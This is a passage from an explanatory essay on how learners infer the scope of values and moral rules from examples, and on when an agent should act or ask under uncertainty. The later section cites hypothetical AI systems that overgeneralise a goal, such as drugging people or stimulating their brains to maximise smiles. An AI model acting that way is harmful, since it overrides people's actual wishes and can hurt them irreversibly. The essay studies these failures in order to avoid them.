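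A low t can still have large effects when the hypotheses differ greatly in size. Navarro and colleagues mention 0.2 as a cautious value that fits their results. On the chocolate ladder, if uninformative examples are drawn from the whole domain, three chocolates would at that value favour chocolate's pleasure over pleasure as such by about a million to 1. The bacterium problem has many ranges of similar size, so the same value leaves the answers almost unchanged.

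*Infants consider both the sample and the sampling process in inductive generalization* (Gweon, Tenenbaum and Schulz, 2010) reports some evidence that infants take account of how a sample was chosen when they generalise from it.

### The dispute over the suspicious-coincidence effect

Xu and Tenenbaum found that adults and children were less willing to extend a new word to other dogs after seeing it applied to three Dalmatians than after seeing it applied to one. Researchers call this the suspicious-coincidence effect. Xu and Tenenbaum explain it by strong sampling, but it might have a simpler cause.

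#### Examples shown one at a time

In *Learning Words in Space and Time* (2011), Spencer, Perone and colleagues point out that participants saw the three nearly identical examples side by side. Seeing them together should make it easier to compare them and remember the specific features they share, which could lead participants to answer narrowly without reasoning about how the examples were sampled. Outside the laboratory, people usually see examples at different times.

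Spencer and colleagues therefore showed the three examples one at a time, for one second each, and went through them twice. They had found the usual effect when all three were visible together, but now it vanished and even seemed to reverse, so that people generalised more broadly after three examples than after one.

Lewis and Frank compared these results using Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. A positive d means broader generalisation from one example than from three. It was 2.0 for Xu and Tenenbaum's adults and 1.0 for the children in their second version. In Spencer and colleagues' two experiments with separate examples, it was −0.6 and −0.3. Both 95% confidence intervals include zero, so neither experiment alone is good evidence of a reversal, but together they are hard to reconcile with a large positive effect.

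#### The order of the trials

Lewis and Frank noticed that the studies also differed in the order of their trials. Xu and Tenenbaum's adults saw the single examples before any of the sets of three, whereas Spencer and colleagues showed the sets of three first in the experiments that found no effect. Lewis and Frank ran 12 online experiments with 50 participants each, and registered their plans for 10 in advance. They varied the timing of the examples, the order of the trials, the grouping of trials, and whether the single example and the set of three had the same made-up name. The table gives the range of d across the three experiments in each cell.

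| Order of trials | Examples shown together | Examples shown one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Single examples first | 1.10 to 1.27 | 1.24 to 1.43 |
| Sets of three first | −0.04 to 0.02 | −0.43 to −0.18 |

The effect was just as large with separate examples as long as the single-example trials came first. When the sets of three came first, it disappeared in both columns, because people then gave narrow answers even for a single example. Lewis and Frank suggest that participants who had already seen three Dalmatians counted the next one as a fourth. If so, participants were applying the size principle to the whole session, although the researchers intended each trial to be independent.

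A weak point in this explanation is that changing the made-up name between trials made no difference, when people should have taken the new name to mean that the new Dalmatian was an example of something else. Lewis and Frank reply that participants had little reason to remember the names because they weren't tested on what they meant. They explain the slight reversal in the bottom right cell only tentatively, and suggest that separate examples made the task harder and people more uncertain.

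Showing the single example to some people and the set of three to others would avoid the problem of order. Goldberg, Emberson and Treves (2015) had already used this kind of design in an unpublished report, *Experiments test whether sequential vs. simultaneous presentation (1) or identical exemplars (2)*. They recruited 511 people online and found the effect whether the examples appeared together or one at a time.

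Goldberg and colleagues also found the effect when the three examples were identical. People may have assumed that the pictures showed three different dogs. If they thought the pictures showed the same dog, they were treating repetition as new evidence.

*Learning words in space and time: Contrasting models of the suspicious coincidence effect* (2021), a later paper from Spencer's side of the debate, presents a formal model of the underlying neural processes that reproduces both the original effect and the reversal with separate examples. But Lewis and Frank found no reversal with separate examples when the single examples came first. A model that attributes the reversal to timing would have to explain why order matters so much more than timing. On present evidence, Lewis and Frank's account of the adult results is more convincing.

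#### Children who know more categories

The results for children are less clear. Jenkins and colleagues repeated Xu and Tenenbaum's experiment with 41 children aged three and a half to five, using Labradors as the narrow kind of dog. Parents reported which categories their child knew. The Bayesian model predicts that children who know more categories will show a stronger effect, because they have a larger number of narrow hypotheses to choose from. In simulations based on the parents' reports, the correlation between a child's knowledge and the size of the simulated effect was 0.82.

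The children did the opposite. Those who knew fewer categories extended the new word to the broader kind, such as other dogs, 26% of the time after one example and never after three. Those who knew more showed no difference. In case the children hadn't realised that the three matching toys were separate examples, Jenkins and colleagues tied ribbons to two of them and tested 23 more children. Among these, the children who knew fewer categories extended the word 6% of the time after three examples. Those who knew more did so 35% of the time, compared with 25% after one example, though this increase could easily be due to chance.

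Each group had only about ten children, and both comparisons used the same single-example group. Still, the model predicted the wrong direction, which needs some explanation. Jenkins and colleagues tried replacing the adults' similarity ratings with children's, which they collected by asking children to put similar toys close together on a table. This reduced the model's average error from 0.35 to 0.13, but it still predicted an effect for the more knowledgeable children.

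They suggest that these children had noticed a pattern in English nouns. Narrow categories often have compound names, such as "sheepdog" or "delivery truck", while broader ones have short names like "dog" and "truck". In a sample of 162 single-part nouns from speech to children, only 4% named subordinate categories. A child who knows this pattern might reasonably take a short word like "fep" to mean dogs in general, even after hearing it used for three Labradors. Adults know the pattern too, but they may not apply it here because the puppet isn't speaking English.

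Jenkins and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly. If it is right, the children had a stronger prior for the broad category, and the experiment isn't evidence against strong sampling.

#### Narrowing without any sampling assumption

Even a reliable effect wouldn't prove that people reason about how examples arise. *A Computational Cognitive Model of Novel Word Generalization* (Nematzadeh, Grant and Stevenson, 2015) describes a model that has no sampling assumption and counts the features that accompany a word. Repeated examples of Dalmatians make the model less likely to connect the word with other breeds, while a variety of dogs makes it more likely to do so. Nematzadeh and colleagues report that the model reproduces the patterns in both the adults' and the children's answers.

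A model that ignores how examples were chosen would narrow its answers after three chocolates from a tasting just as it would after three free choices. To tell the explanations apart, an experiment needs to keep the examples the same and change who chose them, as Xu and Tenenbaum did in their study of teachers and learners. Their study is therefore better evidence that people reason about sampling than experiments that only compare one example with three.

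### Questions to ask about a set of examples

Before applying the size principle to values, a learner should check who picked the examples. If the person picked them freely in daily life, strong sampling is a reasonable starting point. If the person picked them to explain what they value, the learner should consider what else they could have shown. If someone else picked them, a long run of similar examples may reflect the picker's habits. For example, a child whose grandmother always brings chocolate will enjoy a lot of it, whatever the child values.

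The learner also needs to know the range the examples came from. A supermarket's receipts can show that someone buys chocolate when cheese, fruit and flowers are on the next shelf, which a chocolate shop's receipts can't show even if they go back ten years. Someone who leaves the cheese on the shelf may value both and have wanted chocolate that day, so leaving it isn't a negative example. Not buying the cheese makes a narrow value more probable only to the extent that someone with a broader value would sometimes have bought it.

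Finally, the examples may not be independent. If the person bought a box of twelve chocolates and ate one each evening, the learner has seen them enjoy chocolate twelve times but buy it only once. Navarro and colleagues give the example of seventeenth-century European ornithologists, who had seen a great many swans, all of them white, but only in one part of the world. The swans in Australia turned out to be different. Similarly, a learner that has only seen someone working in a chocolate shop might learn more from watching them for one weekend at home than for another year at work.

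## Inferring how far a moral rule reaches

Most experiments on the size principle use nouns or numbers, but a few test it on rules of conduct, which raise the same problem as values. A boy whose father says "Don't hit your sister" has to work out whether the rule also covers letting a friend hit her, knocking her over by accident or hitting a stranger. Parents rarely spell this out, so he has to infer it, often from a few occasions when someone broke the rule.

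### Doing harm and allowing it

Many moral rules cover what people do but not what they allow. For example, most people think they should keep their promises, but not that they have to stop others from breaking theirs. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, argue that a child could learn this from very little evidence by using the size principle.

The child considers two hypotheses. An act-based rule forbids producing an outcome, such as a broken promise. A consequence-based rule also forbids allowing it. Everything that violates the first rule also violates the second, so the hypotheses are nested. If adults object only when the child personally breaks a promise, both rules fit, and the size principle favours the act-based one because it forbids less.

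The argument depends on what adults say to children. *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (May, 2023) says that Nichols relies on ordinary experience and a collection of recorded conversations with children, which suggest that adults often tell a child only what that child should or shouldn't do. Jennifer Wright and Karen Bartsch also analysed recorded conversations and found that parents rarely explain moral rules to young children. When they do, they mostly say things like "No!" or "Don't!", which give the child an example of a violation but not the scope of the rule.

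In the 2016 experiments, people learned an unfamiliar rule from sample violations. One violation in which someone intentionally caused the outcome was enough for them to infer that the rule was act-based.

That is surprisingly quick. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a child could violate the broader rule in 20 equally likely ways, ten by doing something and ten by allowing something. One violation by doing would then favour the act-based rule by only 2 to 1, and it would take four to reach 16 to 1. The ratio would be higher if there were many more ways to allow an outcome than to produce it, but it is hard to count what someone allows, since even a sleeping person allows every theft in town. The other possible explanation for the speed is that people already expect rules to be act-based.

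### Where the expectation of act-based rules comes from

Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, propose that people learn this expectation, though it could also be innate. If most of the rules someone knows are act-based, they may form an overhypothesis that rules usually are, just as someone who has opened many bags of single-coloured marbles expects the next bag to contain only one colour too.

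Ayars and Nichols tested this in three studies. In the first, participants learned either three act-based rules or three consequence-based ones, and then a new rule. Those who had learned consequence-based rules were more likely to think that the new rule also prohibited allowing the outcome. In the second, learning three consequence-based rules had a larger effect than learning one. In the third, participants read examples of laws and then learned a new rule. Some of the laws applied only to what people did on purpose, while others, called strict liability laws, also punished accidents. People who had read strict liability laws were more likely to think the new rule covered accidents too.

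These results show that the expectation responds to evidence, which counts against its being a fixed innate constraint. But they don't show that people originally learned it. We might expect someone who had learned it over a lifetime to change their mind more slowly. Suppose a participant already knew 200 act-based rules and no consequence-based ones. If they added one to each count, as in the earlier examples, they would put the probability that the next rule is consequence-based at 1/202, or about 0.5%. Learning three more rules, all consequence-based, would raise this only to 4/205, or about 2%.

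So if the effect in the studies was larger than that, participants probably treated the experiment as a new setting with its own kind of rules, like a new collection of bags. People need to learn this way if families, schools and countries have different kinds of rules. However, an innate expectation that local evidence can override could produce the same results. Ayars and Nichols claim only that the expectation might be learned, and the studies support that claim.

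### Rules for one group or for everyone

A rule can also be broad or narrow in the people it applies to. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, call a rule parochial if it binds only some groups and inclusive if it binds everyone. They cite the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's report that the Mbuti, a people of central Africa, thought it wrong to steal from one another but fine to steal from villagers.

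#### The island experiment

Partington and colleagues showed 480 adults a picture of an island with about 100 inhabitants. On most islands, some inhabitants were Hibbles and the rest were Glerks. About 35% of each group wore a ribbon. A video then highlighted four ribbon-wearers from one group and said of each, "This is against the rule." Participants decided whether other individuals were also breaking the rule, including a ribbon-wearer from the other group and a purple, spiky visitor called a Zorg. They also stated the rule in their own words, then repeated the task with hats.

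The group that supplied the violations made up 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the island, and each participant saw only one version. In the 20% version, seven Glerks and 28 Hibbles wore ribbons. If the rule forbids ribbons only for Glerks, there are seven possible violations, and if it forbids them for everyone, there are 35. Each highlighted Glerk therefore favours the parochial rule by 5 to 1, and four favour it by 625 to 1. In the 80% version, four violations favour it by only about 2.4 to 1.

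The table compares the adults' answers about the other group with those of a Bayesian learner with equal priors. If we treat the adults' percentages as posterior probabilities, the last column gives the prior odds a Bayesian learner would need to reach them.

| Sampled group's share of the island | Rule applies to the other group: unbiased learner | Adults | Prior odds for an inclusive rule needed to match the adults |
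|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 1% | 28% | 240 to 1 |
| 50% | 6% | 39% | 10 to 1 |
| 80% | 29% | 48% | 2 to 1 |
| 100% | 50% | 70% | 2 to 1 |

The adults were more likely to infer an inclusive rule when the violations came from a larger group, as the size principle predicts. When they stated the rule themselves, 30% of their statements were inclusive at a share of 20%, and 78% were at a share of 100%.

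A rival theory is that people automatically treat whatever a group does as a rule for that group. In earlier experiments by Steven Roberts and colleagues, children heard that Hibbles eat red berries and Glerks eat purple ones, and most then said it was not okay for a Glerk to eat a red berry. But on the island, both groups wore ribbons equally often, so their behaviour can't explain why the answers changed with the size of the group. Partington and colleagues accept that group biases may matter outside the laboratory, for example by affecting which evidence people look for.

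#### Are people biased towards inclusive rules?

At every group size, adults inferred an inclusive rule more often than the unbiased learner did. Partington and colleagues suggest that people may start by expecting rules to apply to everyone, an expectation that could itself be an overhypothesis. They also mention that people may favour an inclusive rule because it is a simpler explanation.

However, no single prior explains the answers, since the odds in the table range from 2:1 to 240:1. The adults responded to group size, but much less strongly than the size principle requires, possibly because they didn't think the four violations were a random sample of all violations. In the mixed model of Navarro and colleagues, each example has only some chance of coming from the true kind. Suppose that chance is 8% (chosen here to fit the data) and the priors are equal, so there is no bias towards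 inclusive rules. The model then gives 25%, 42% and 48% for the first three islands, close to the adults' 28%, 39% and 48%.

Careless answers could have had a similar effect. Partington and colleagues couldn't interpret 12% of the adults' trials, so some participants may have misunderstood or guessed. Even a little guessing would push an answer that should be under 1% towards 50%.

The best evidence that people expect rules to be inclusive comes from the island with only one group, where 70% of answers were inclusive even though the size principle favours neither hypothesis. However, participants who saw only one group may never have thought of a rule limited to that group.

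The simple model also can't easily explain how adults judged the visitor. At a share of 20%, they applied the rule to the Zorg 42% of the time and to the Hibbles 28% of the time. Perhaps they noticed that nobody had objected to the 28 Hibbles in ribbons, whereas the Zorg had only just arrived. A learner whose only hypotheses are "Glerks" and "everyone" can't make that distinction.

#### Younger and older children

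Partington and colleagues then tested 120 children aged five to eight over video calls, using only the 20% and 80% islands. Overall, the children applied the rule to the other group 52% of the time when the violations came from the smaller group and 55% when they came from the larger one. But when the violations came from the smaller group, children aged five and six applied the rule to the other group 66% of the time, compared with 38% for those aged seven and eight.

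The result is similar when the visitor is also considered. The older children limited the rule to the sampled group in 17 of 51 trials with the smaller group and 8 of 45 with the larger one. The younger children did so in 4 of 47 and 7 of 45 trials, so there is no sign that they took the group's size into account.

In 22% of trials, which these totals leave out, a child didn't apply the rule even to another member of the sampled group, so some children may have found the task confusing. When the children stated the rule themselves, they were more sensitive to the evidence. Across all ages, 45% of the rules they stated were parochial with the smaller group and 31% with the larger one. Partington and colleagues report some of this sensitivity even in the younger children.

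Children can use the same kind of statistical evidence at a much younger age when learning about preferences. In a 2010 study by Tamar Kushnir, Fei Xu and Henry Wellman, three- and four-year-olds saw someone pick blue flowers from a box of mostly red circles and inferred that the person preferred blue flowers. Partington and colleagues point to other studies in which children extended rules from one person to another but treated preferences as personal. If that is right, a bias towards inclusive rules is little help in learning about values such as the pleasure of chocolate. A child may assume that everyone has to follow a rule about sharing chocolate without assuming that everyone likes chocolate.

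#### Evidence from disagreement

People can also learn about a rule's scope from who accepts it. Nichols, as May describes, compares this to a child in Australia who learns that July is a winter month, and then hears people in films call it a summer month. She could conclude that one side is wrong, or that the answer depends on the hemisphere. In *Rational learners and metaethics*, Ayars and Nichols report several experiments in which people used the degree of agreement about a claim to infer whether it was universally true. Agreement gives a learner evidence that violations alone don't provide. But agreement within one society can't show whether people elsewhere would agree, because it includes only that society's members.

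### Innate grammar and emotion

The main alternative to the view that people learn moral rules is that they are born with a moral grammar. A standard argument for it uses two cases in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Most people think a bystander may divert the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person, but may not push someone off a footbridge to stop it. According to the doctrine of double effect, causing a death as a means to a good outcome is worse than causing it as a side effect, and only the footbridge death is a means.

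John Mikhail argues that children couldn't learn such abstract distinctions from what they hear, so they must have an innate faculty for acquiring them. Mikhail develops John Rawls's suggestion that moral thinking resembles language as Noam Chomsky describes it, as Phelan explains in a review of Mikhail's book *Elements of Moral Cognition*. Rex and Abrantes (2016), in *Moral Nativism*, find little evidence that moral judgements work this way, though they think the ease with which people learn some moral norms suggests that the brain is somehow prepared for them.

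Nichols, in *Rational Rules* (2021), extends the learning account to many features of moral rules, including how far they reach. The harms someone causes intentionally are a subset of the harms they foresee. In May's example, one child makes a classmate cry to create a diversion, and another makes a classmate cry by setting off the fire alarm. If adults object only to intentional cases like the first, the size principle favours a rule that covers only intentional harms.

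This answers the claim that such rules are impossible to learn, but nativists usually make the weaker claim that children are unlikely to learn them from the evidence they get. The size principle also can't supply the hypotheses it compares. A child who has no idea of intention can't consider a rule about intentional harm, however many examples they hear. That idea could be innate even if the child learns which rules use it. The participants in these experiments had all known many rules for years, so none of the experiments shows how a child learns their first one. The invented rules were also much simpler than the rules about self-defence or negligence that nativists want to explain.

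Another rival account holds that moral distinctions come from emotion, so people object to pushing someone off a footbridge because the thought upsets them more than the thought of pulling a switch. But in *Moral dilemmas and moral rules*, Nichols and Mallon found a similar difference in people's judgements when the two cases were rewritten to have very little emotional force. The island experiment is further evidence against this account, since a ribbon is no more upsetting on a small group than on a large one.

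Emotion may still explain why people treat some rules as moral and others as mere conventions. In his earlier book *Sentimental Rules*, Nichols argued that treating a violation as moral requires both a rule and an emotional response. As evidence, he cited studies in which psychopaths, who lack the usual response to other people's suffering, failed to treat harmful actions as distinctively moral violations. If he was right, emotion affects how seriously people take a rule, while the examples they learn it from affect how broad they think it is.

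### Rules that cover omissions

May's main worry about the psychology is that broad rules are common. People often wrong each other through omissions or side effects, such as unpaid debts, unanswered emails, unwashed dishes and forgotten birthdays. If children mostly hear about intentional acts, a theory of moral learning must also explain how they learn the broad rules.

One clear example could be enough to show that a rule covers more than a person's own actions. If a parent scolds a boy for letting the baby play with scissors, the rule must also cover what he lets happen. In the same way, the example of the hot bath ruled out a value limited to the pleasures of taste. An omission is also easier to learn about when it has a name, as a forgotten birthday does.

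But many omissions are still wrong, even if they are less serious than acts. In *Learning Moral Rules* (2018), Lopez, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, describes a child who upsets a friend by taking her cookie, and another who upsets a friend by not sharing his own. Adults may scold both children, but the first more harshly. Lopez thinks that a few such observations could teach a child the general distinction between acts and omissions. That seems plausible, but it requires more than the two nested rules, which determine only whether something is a violation, not how bad it is. The learner would need hypotheses about the severity of each violation, and the size principle doesn't provide a way to score those.

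The child also needs a default for cases that nobody has mentioned. Paladino (2023), in a review of *Rational Rules*, describes Nichols's suggestion that learners infer one from the kind of rules a teacher states. If the teacher lists only what is forbidden, the learner infers that everything else is permitted, and if the list covers only what is permitted, that everything else is forbidden. Both inferences are reasonable if the teacher meant the list to be complete, but a parent who says "Don't!" in response to what the child is about to do is not trying to list everything that is forbidden.

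### Sound inferences from skewed examples

A learner can reason well and still infer a narrower rule than its teachers hold. Suppose two parents believe that their son shouldn't break his sister's toys or stand by while a friend breaks them, and he has equally many opportunities to do each. If the parents scolded him for a random sample of violations, three scoldings for breaking toys would favour the act-based rule, which forbids only breaking them, over the parents' rule by 2³, or 8 to 1.

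But the parents can easily tell when he has broken something, and they seldom find out that he stood by while something broke. Suppose they notice an act 20 times as often as an omission. Even if they hold the broader rule, 20 out of 21 scoldings will then be for acts, so three scoldings for acts favour the act-based rule by only (21/20)³, or about 1.2 to 1. The boy doesn't know how much his parents miss, so he will be far more confident in the act-based rule than he should be.

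The same can happen with groups. A girl who meets only children from her own school will hear adults object only when someone hurts a schoolmate, although the adults think it is wrong to hurt anyone. If she expects rules to apply broadly, she may get this one right despite the skewed examples. But that expectation would mislead her about a rule that applies only to her school, such as one about uniforms.

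In these cases the learner gets the teachers' rule wrong, but it could also correctly learn a bad rule. A child in a society where only men can vote may correctly infer that adults there want to exclude women, but that doesn't justify excluding them. May makes the general point that what parents or society consider a violation "isn't necessarily a good guide to ethics". *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* argues similarly that philosophers can't rely on their moral intuitions just because a sophisticated learning process produced them. They still have to give reasons for trusting them.

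Nichols agrees that learning a rule rationally doesn't make it a good one. According to Paladino, Nichols judges rules partly by whether they suit human psychology and are likely to last. A rule does better if it is simple and undemanding, fits people's emotions, doesn't seem unfair, and others follow it too. Nichols thinks act-based rules do better than consequence-based ones by this standard. That is a reason to keep some narrow rules even after discovering the examples were skewed. But a rule can also last because the people it harms have little power to change it.

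Nichols suggests that different evidence could lead people to more inclusive moral views. May doubts that this explains some of the most important changes. In the United States, attitudes towards gay people improved within a few decades across many age groups, ethnicities and religious denominations, so the change didn't come mainly from children learning broader rules from their parents. May thinks a larger factor was that people already loved and respected a child, friend or colleague who later came out as gay. They then had to ask how they could accept that person's relationship but reject others like it. Many resolved the inconsistency by accepting the other relationships too, which differs from inferring a rule from a sample of violations.

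## Acting or asking while the level is uncertain

After a few examples, a learner has often ruled out some levels but still considers two or three possible. It may have to buy a present or plan a weekend before it sees more evidence. What it should do depends on how probable each level is and how bad each mistake would be.

### Three ways to get the level wrong

A learner can choose a level of abstraction that is too narrow. Suppose someone values pleasure as such, and a learner that has only seen them enjoy chocolates keeps buying them truffles. The person would have preferred a concert, but they enjoy every truffle, so they have little reason to complain. The learner could notice its error if the person showed that they value something its level leaves out, for example by spending their own money on records. A learner that chooses everything for the person may never see this evidence, because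 it never offers a record.

The level can also be too broad. A learner who thinks any pleasure counts might slip a euphoric drug into the person's drink, or arrange flattery that the person enjoys but would rather not hear. The sign is that the person objects to something the level includes, perhaps by saying, "That was pleasant, but I didn't want it."

Finally, the learner can be on the wrong ladder. Perhaps the person valued the chocolates because they came from a friend. The learner buys a box at the supermarket and the person shrugs, but a letter from the friend delights them. The learner's level includes things the person doesn't value and leaves out things they do. Moving up the ladder doesn't help, because the first level broad enough to include the letter also includes warm baths, cheese and the supermarket chocolates. A learner that saw only the reaction to the letter would probably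 conclude that its level was too narrow, so it needs both reactions to recognise the error.

### Why a level that is too broad can go unnoticed

People want most of the things that give them pleasure in everyday life. "Pleasure" and "pleasure the person wants" therefore give the same predictions about chocolates, baths and songs, and more examples of that kind won't distinguish them. Their predictions differ only when the learner can do something new, such as obtain the drug.

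Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, describe the same problem with the concept of death. People could once define death as the heart stopping, because it always came with permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain. Then surgeons learned to replace hearts. An AI police officer using the old definition would count the operation as a killing and arrest the surgeons. Franklin and colleagues use the term "model splintering" for cases where features that used to occur together no longer do, so a concept based on them no longer applies clearly. They also mention CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end during training. When researchers moved the coin, the trained agents tended to ignore it and run to the right.

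A learner that looks for the best option is especially likely to find the cases where its level is wrong. Suppose it has 1,000 treats to choose from, of which 999 are ordinary pleasures and one is the drug. If the drug is the most pleasant, a learner that picks the most pleasant treat will choose it every time, while one that picks at random will choose it one time in 1,000.

Soares (2015) gives a more extreme example in *The Value Learning Problem*. A system aims to produce as many signs of positive emotion as possible. Until now, nearly everything that smiled was human, but the easiest way to produce a huge number of smiles is to build small machines that imitate them. If the programmers insist on real humans, the system might drug them. If the programmers forbid drugs, it might stimulate the pleasure centres of people's brains directly. Each new rule blocks one wrong result but leaves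 the system's goal too broad.

### Weighing the costs

Suppose a learner is planning a surprise weekend for someone. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the person values only the pleasure of chocolate and a 40% chance that they value pleasure in general. It can act narrowly and plan a weekend of chocolate tasting, or act broadly and plan concerts and a spa visit.

If the person's value is broad, the chocolate weekend costs 5, for the other pleasures they miss. If it is narrow, the concerts and spa cost 20, because they use up a weekend and a good deal of money on things the person doesn't care about. Asking costs 1, because it spoils some of the surprise. The right weekend costs nothing. (All these figures are invented.) The expected costs are

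- acting narrowly: 0.4 × 5 = 2
- acting broadly: 0.6 × 20 = 12
- asking, then acting on a truthful answer: 1

The learner should therefore ask. More generally, if the probability of the broad level is p, the expected loss is 5p from acting narrowly, 20(1 − p) from acting broadly and 1 from asking. Asking is better than acting narrowly when p is above 20%, and better than acting broadly when p is below 95%.

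| Probability of the broad level | Acting narrowly | Acting broadly | Asking | Best choice | Best choice if asking is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 18 | 1 | Act narrowly | Act narrowly |
| 40% | 2 | 12 | 1 | Ask | Act narrowly |
| 70% | 3.5 | 6 | 1 | Ask | Act narrowly |
| 90% | 4.5 | 2 | 1 | Ask | Act broadly |
| 97% | 4.85 | 0.6 | 1 | Act broadly | Act broadly |

At 70%, the broad level is more probable, but a learner who can't ask should still act narrowly. Wrongly acting broadly is four times as bad as wrongly acting narrowly, so the learner should act broadly only when p is above 80%. As in hypothesis averaging, the learner takes every level into account, but it also considers how bad each mistake would be, so it doesn't always act on the most probable level.

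#### The value of an answer

Decision theorists call the expected benefit of an answer its value of information. At 40%, the learner's best choice without an answer has an expected loss of 2. A truthful answer reduces that loss to 0, so the answer is worth 2. The learner should ask if asking adds a loss of 1, but not if it adds a loss of 3. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to Dennis Lindley in 1956 and Ronald Howard in 1966.

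In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply this rule to AI agents built on language models. A common alternative, asking until the agent's confidence passes a fixed threshold, doesn't account for the stakes. If the losses from the two mistakes in the example were 0.5 and 2 instead of 5 and 20, the learner would be as uncertain as before, but the expected loss from acting narrowly would be only 0.2, so it shouldn't ask.

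Dong and colleagues tested the rule with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one task, the agent saw which flights a user had chosen in five earlier rounds and could ask about their preferences before predicting their next choice. In another, the agent earned 1 point for correctly guessing an animal and 10 for a correct medical diagnosis. Across all the tasks and penalties for asking, the rule did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The main weakness is that the language model has to estimate the probabilities itself, so the agent won't ask if the model wrongly puts nearly all the probability on one level.

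The loss from asking a question also varies. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers agents on several tasks that all depend on one person's attention, so a question about one task leaves less attention for the others. If the loss from asking is 3 instead of 1, the learner should ask only when p is between 60% and 85%. If it is more than 4, the learner should never ask, because the expected loss from the better of the two actions is never more than 4.

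### Mistakes that the person can correct

Sometimes acting first is better than asking. Suppose the learner is choosing a treat for this evening instead of planning a weekend. It brings a chocolate, and if that is wrong, the person asks for music instead. If the wrong treat and the correction together count as a loss of 1.5, acting narrowly has an expected loss of 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6, which is less than the loss from asking.

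Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant that makes this comparison. When users could correct its answers to ambiguous questions, it often concluded that asking first had no advantage. In a separate household planning task, it satisfied 56–59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask, and asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did slightly better than an assistant that always asked. But a language model played the user, so the results don't show how well real people would answer or how patiently they would correct mistakes.

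Corrections also work better for some of the three errors than for others. The person may rarely correct a learner that generalises too narrowly, because they like the chocolate. A learner that generalises too broadly may do something the person can't reverse, such as giving them an addictive drug.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes an agent that asks a mentor for help in situations unlike any it has seen. Under certain assumptions, the agent eventually performs nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less. But it needs a measure of how similar two situations are. Pleasure from a drug may feel just like earlier pleasures and differ only in its cause, so whether it counts as unfamiliar depends on whether the measure includes causes.

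A learner with nobody to ask may still have the option of not acting. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) models an agent that gets a reward of 0 if it abstains. If it acts, it can gain at most 1, but its losses have no limit. On the chocolate ladder, the learner often has a safe option that is better than doing nothing. Another chocolate fits all five levels, so it is a reasonable choice unless the whole ladder is wrong.

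### Which question to ask

A question is worth asking only if different answers would lead the learner to do different things. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues criticise methods that choose the question expected to reduce uncertainty the most. Suppose the learner has narrowed the level down to two equally likely options, pleasure as such and all the goods in a life. Asking about friendship would tell it which level is right. But if it is choosing between a bath and a concert, both levels include both activities, so the answer would not affect its choice.

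#### Three questions for five levels

A learner that does need to know the exact level can find it with at most three yes-or-no questions, if the five-level ladder is correct and the person answers truthfully. Each time, it should ask whether something matters to the person in the same way as the chocolates did, since someone could love cheese for an unrelated reason.

1. The learner first asks about cheese. A "no" leaves the pleasures of chocolate and of sweet food, and a "yes" leaves the three broader levels.
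2. After a "no", it asks about honey, which separates the two remaining levels. After a "yes", it asks about a warm bath. If the bath doesn't count, the level is the pleasures of taste.
3. If the bath does count, the learner asks about something good but not pleasant, such as sitting up all night with a sick friend. A "yes" means all the goods in a life, and a "no" means pleasure as such.

Two questions wouldn't always be enough, because they have only four possible sequences of answers. Each further question doubles the number of levels the learner can tell apart, so ten questions are enough for a ladder of 1,024 levels.

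If some levels are much more probable than others, asking the questions in a different order may be faster on average. With equal priors, chocolate's pleasure had a posterior of 77% after a single chocolate example. A learner that then asks about honey first, and works upwards only as long as the answer is "yes", will need about 1.3 questions on average, compared with 2.0 if it starts with cheese. In the worst case, though, starting with honey will take four questions.

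#### Comparing ideas instead of refining one

A learner can also waste questions by working out the exact limits of a wrong idea. Arbital, an online encyclopedia with articles on AI alignment, illustrates this with an old story about a neural network trained to detect camouflaged tanks. All the photographs with tanks were taken on sunny days and all those without on cloudy days, so the network learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. If such a network could ask questions, it might ask about pictures of medium brightness to find out exactly how bright a picture must be to count as showing a tank. It would learn much more by asking about a picture of a tank on a cloudy day.

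The same could happen if a learner asked about chocolate with 70%, 80% and 90% cocoa. It would find out how dark the person likes their chocolate, but not whether honey counts.

Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, discuss KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, which avoids this problem. The learner keeps a list of plausible hypotheses, classifies a case only when they all agree, and otherwise asks. On the chocolate ladder, every truthful answer about a disputed case rules out at least one level, so the learner needs at most four answers.

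But the method works only if the right hypothesis is on the list. If the person valued the chocolate as a gift, all five levels still include a chocolate bought by the learner at the supermarket, so the learner will be confident and wrong. The method also treats all disagreements alike, whether a mistake would waste an evening or ruin someone's health.

#### Near misses and varied positives

A negative example is most informative when it is a near miss, meaning it differs from the valued examples in only one important respect. If the person doesn't value honey the way they value chocolate, that answer rules out four of the five levels. Learning that they don't value a parking fine rules out none, because no level included it.

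Positive examples can rule out only levels that are too narrow, so they help most when they are far from the earlier ones. They work well with negative examples. If cheese counts but a warm bath doesn't, the only level left is the pleasures of taste. A helpful teacher who knows the level of their own value could give both examples immediately, but the learner has to ask several questions because it doesn't know where the boundary is.

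A near miss can mislead if it differs in more ways than the learner realises. A vegan may refuse honey for reasons unrelated to sweetness, so the learner should also ask about a ripe peach. A near miss can also show that the learner has left out a level. If someone would value the pleasure of a concert but not the same pleasure from a pill, "pleasure as such" is too broad for them, and the learner needs to add a level for pleasures that come about in the right way.

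#### Noisy and made-up answers

So far, the person's answers have always been correct. Suppose instead that one answer in ten is wrong, whichever level is the true one. In the weekend example, a person with the narrow value will mislead the learner with probability 0.6 × 0.1, at a cost of 20, and a person with the broad value will do so with probability 0.4 × 0.1, at a cost of 5. The expected cost of asking is then

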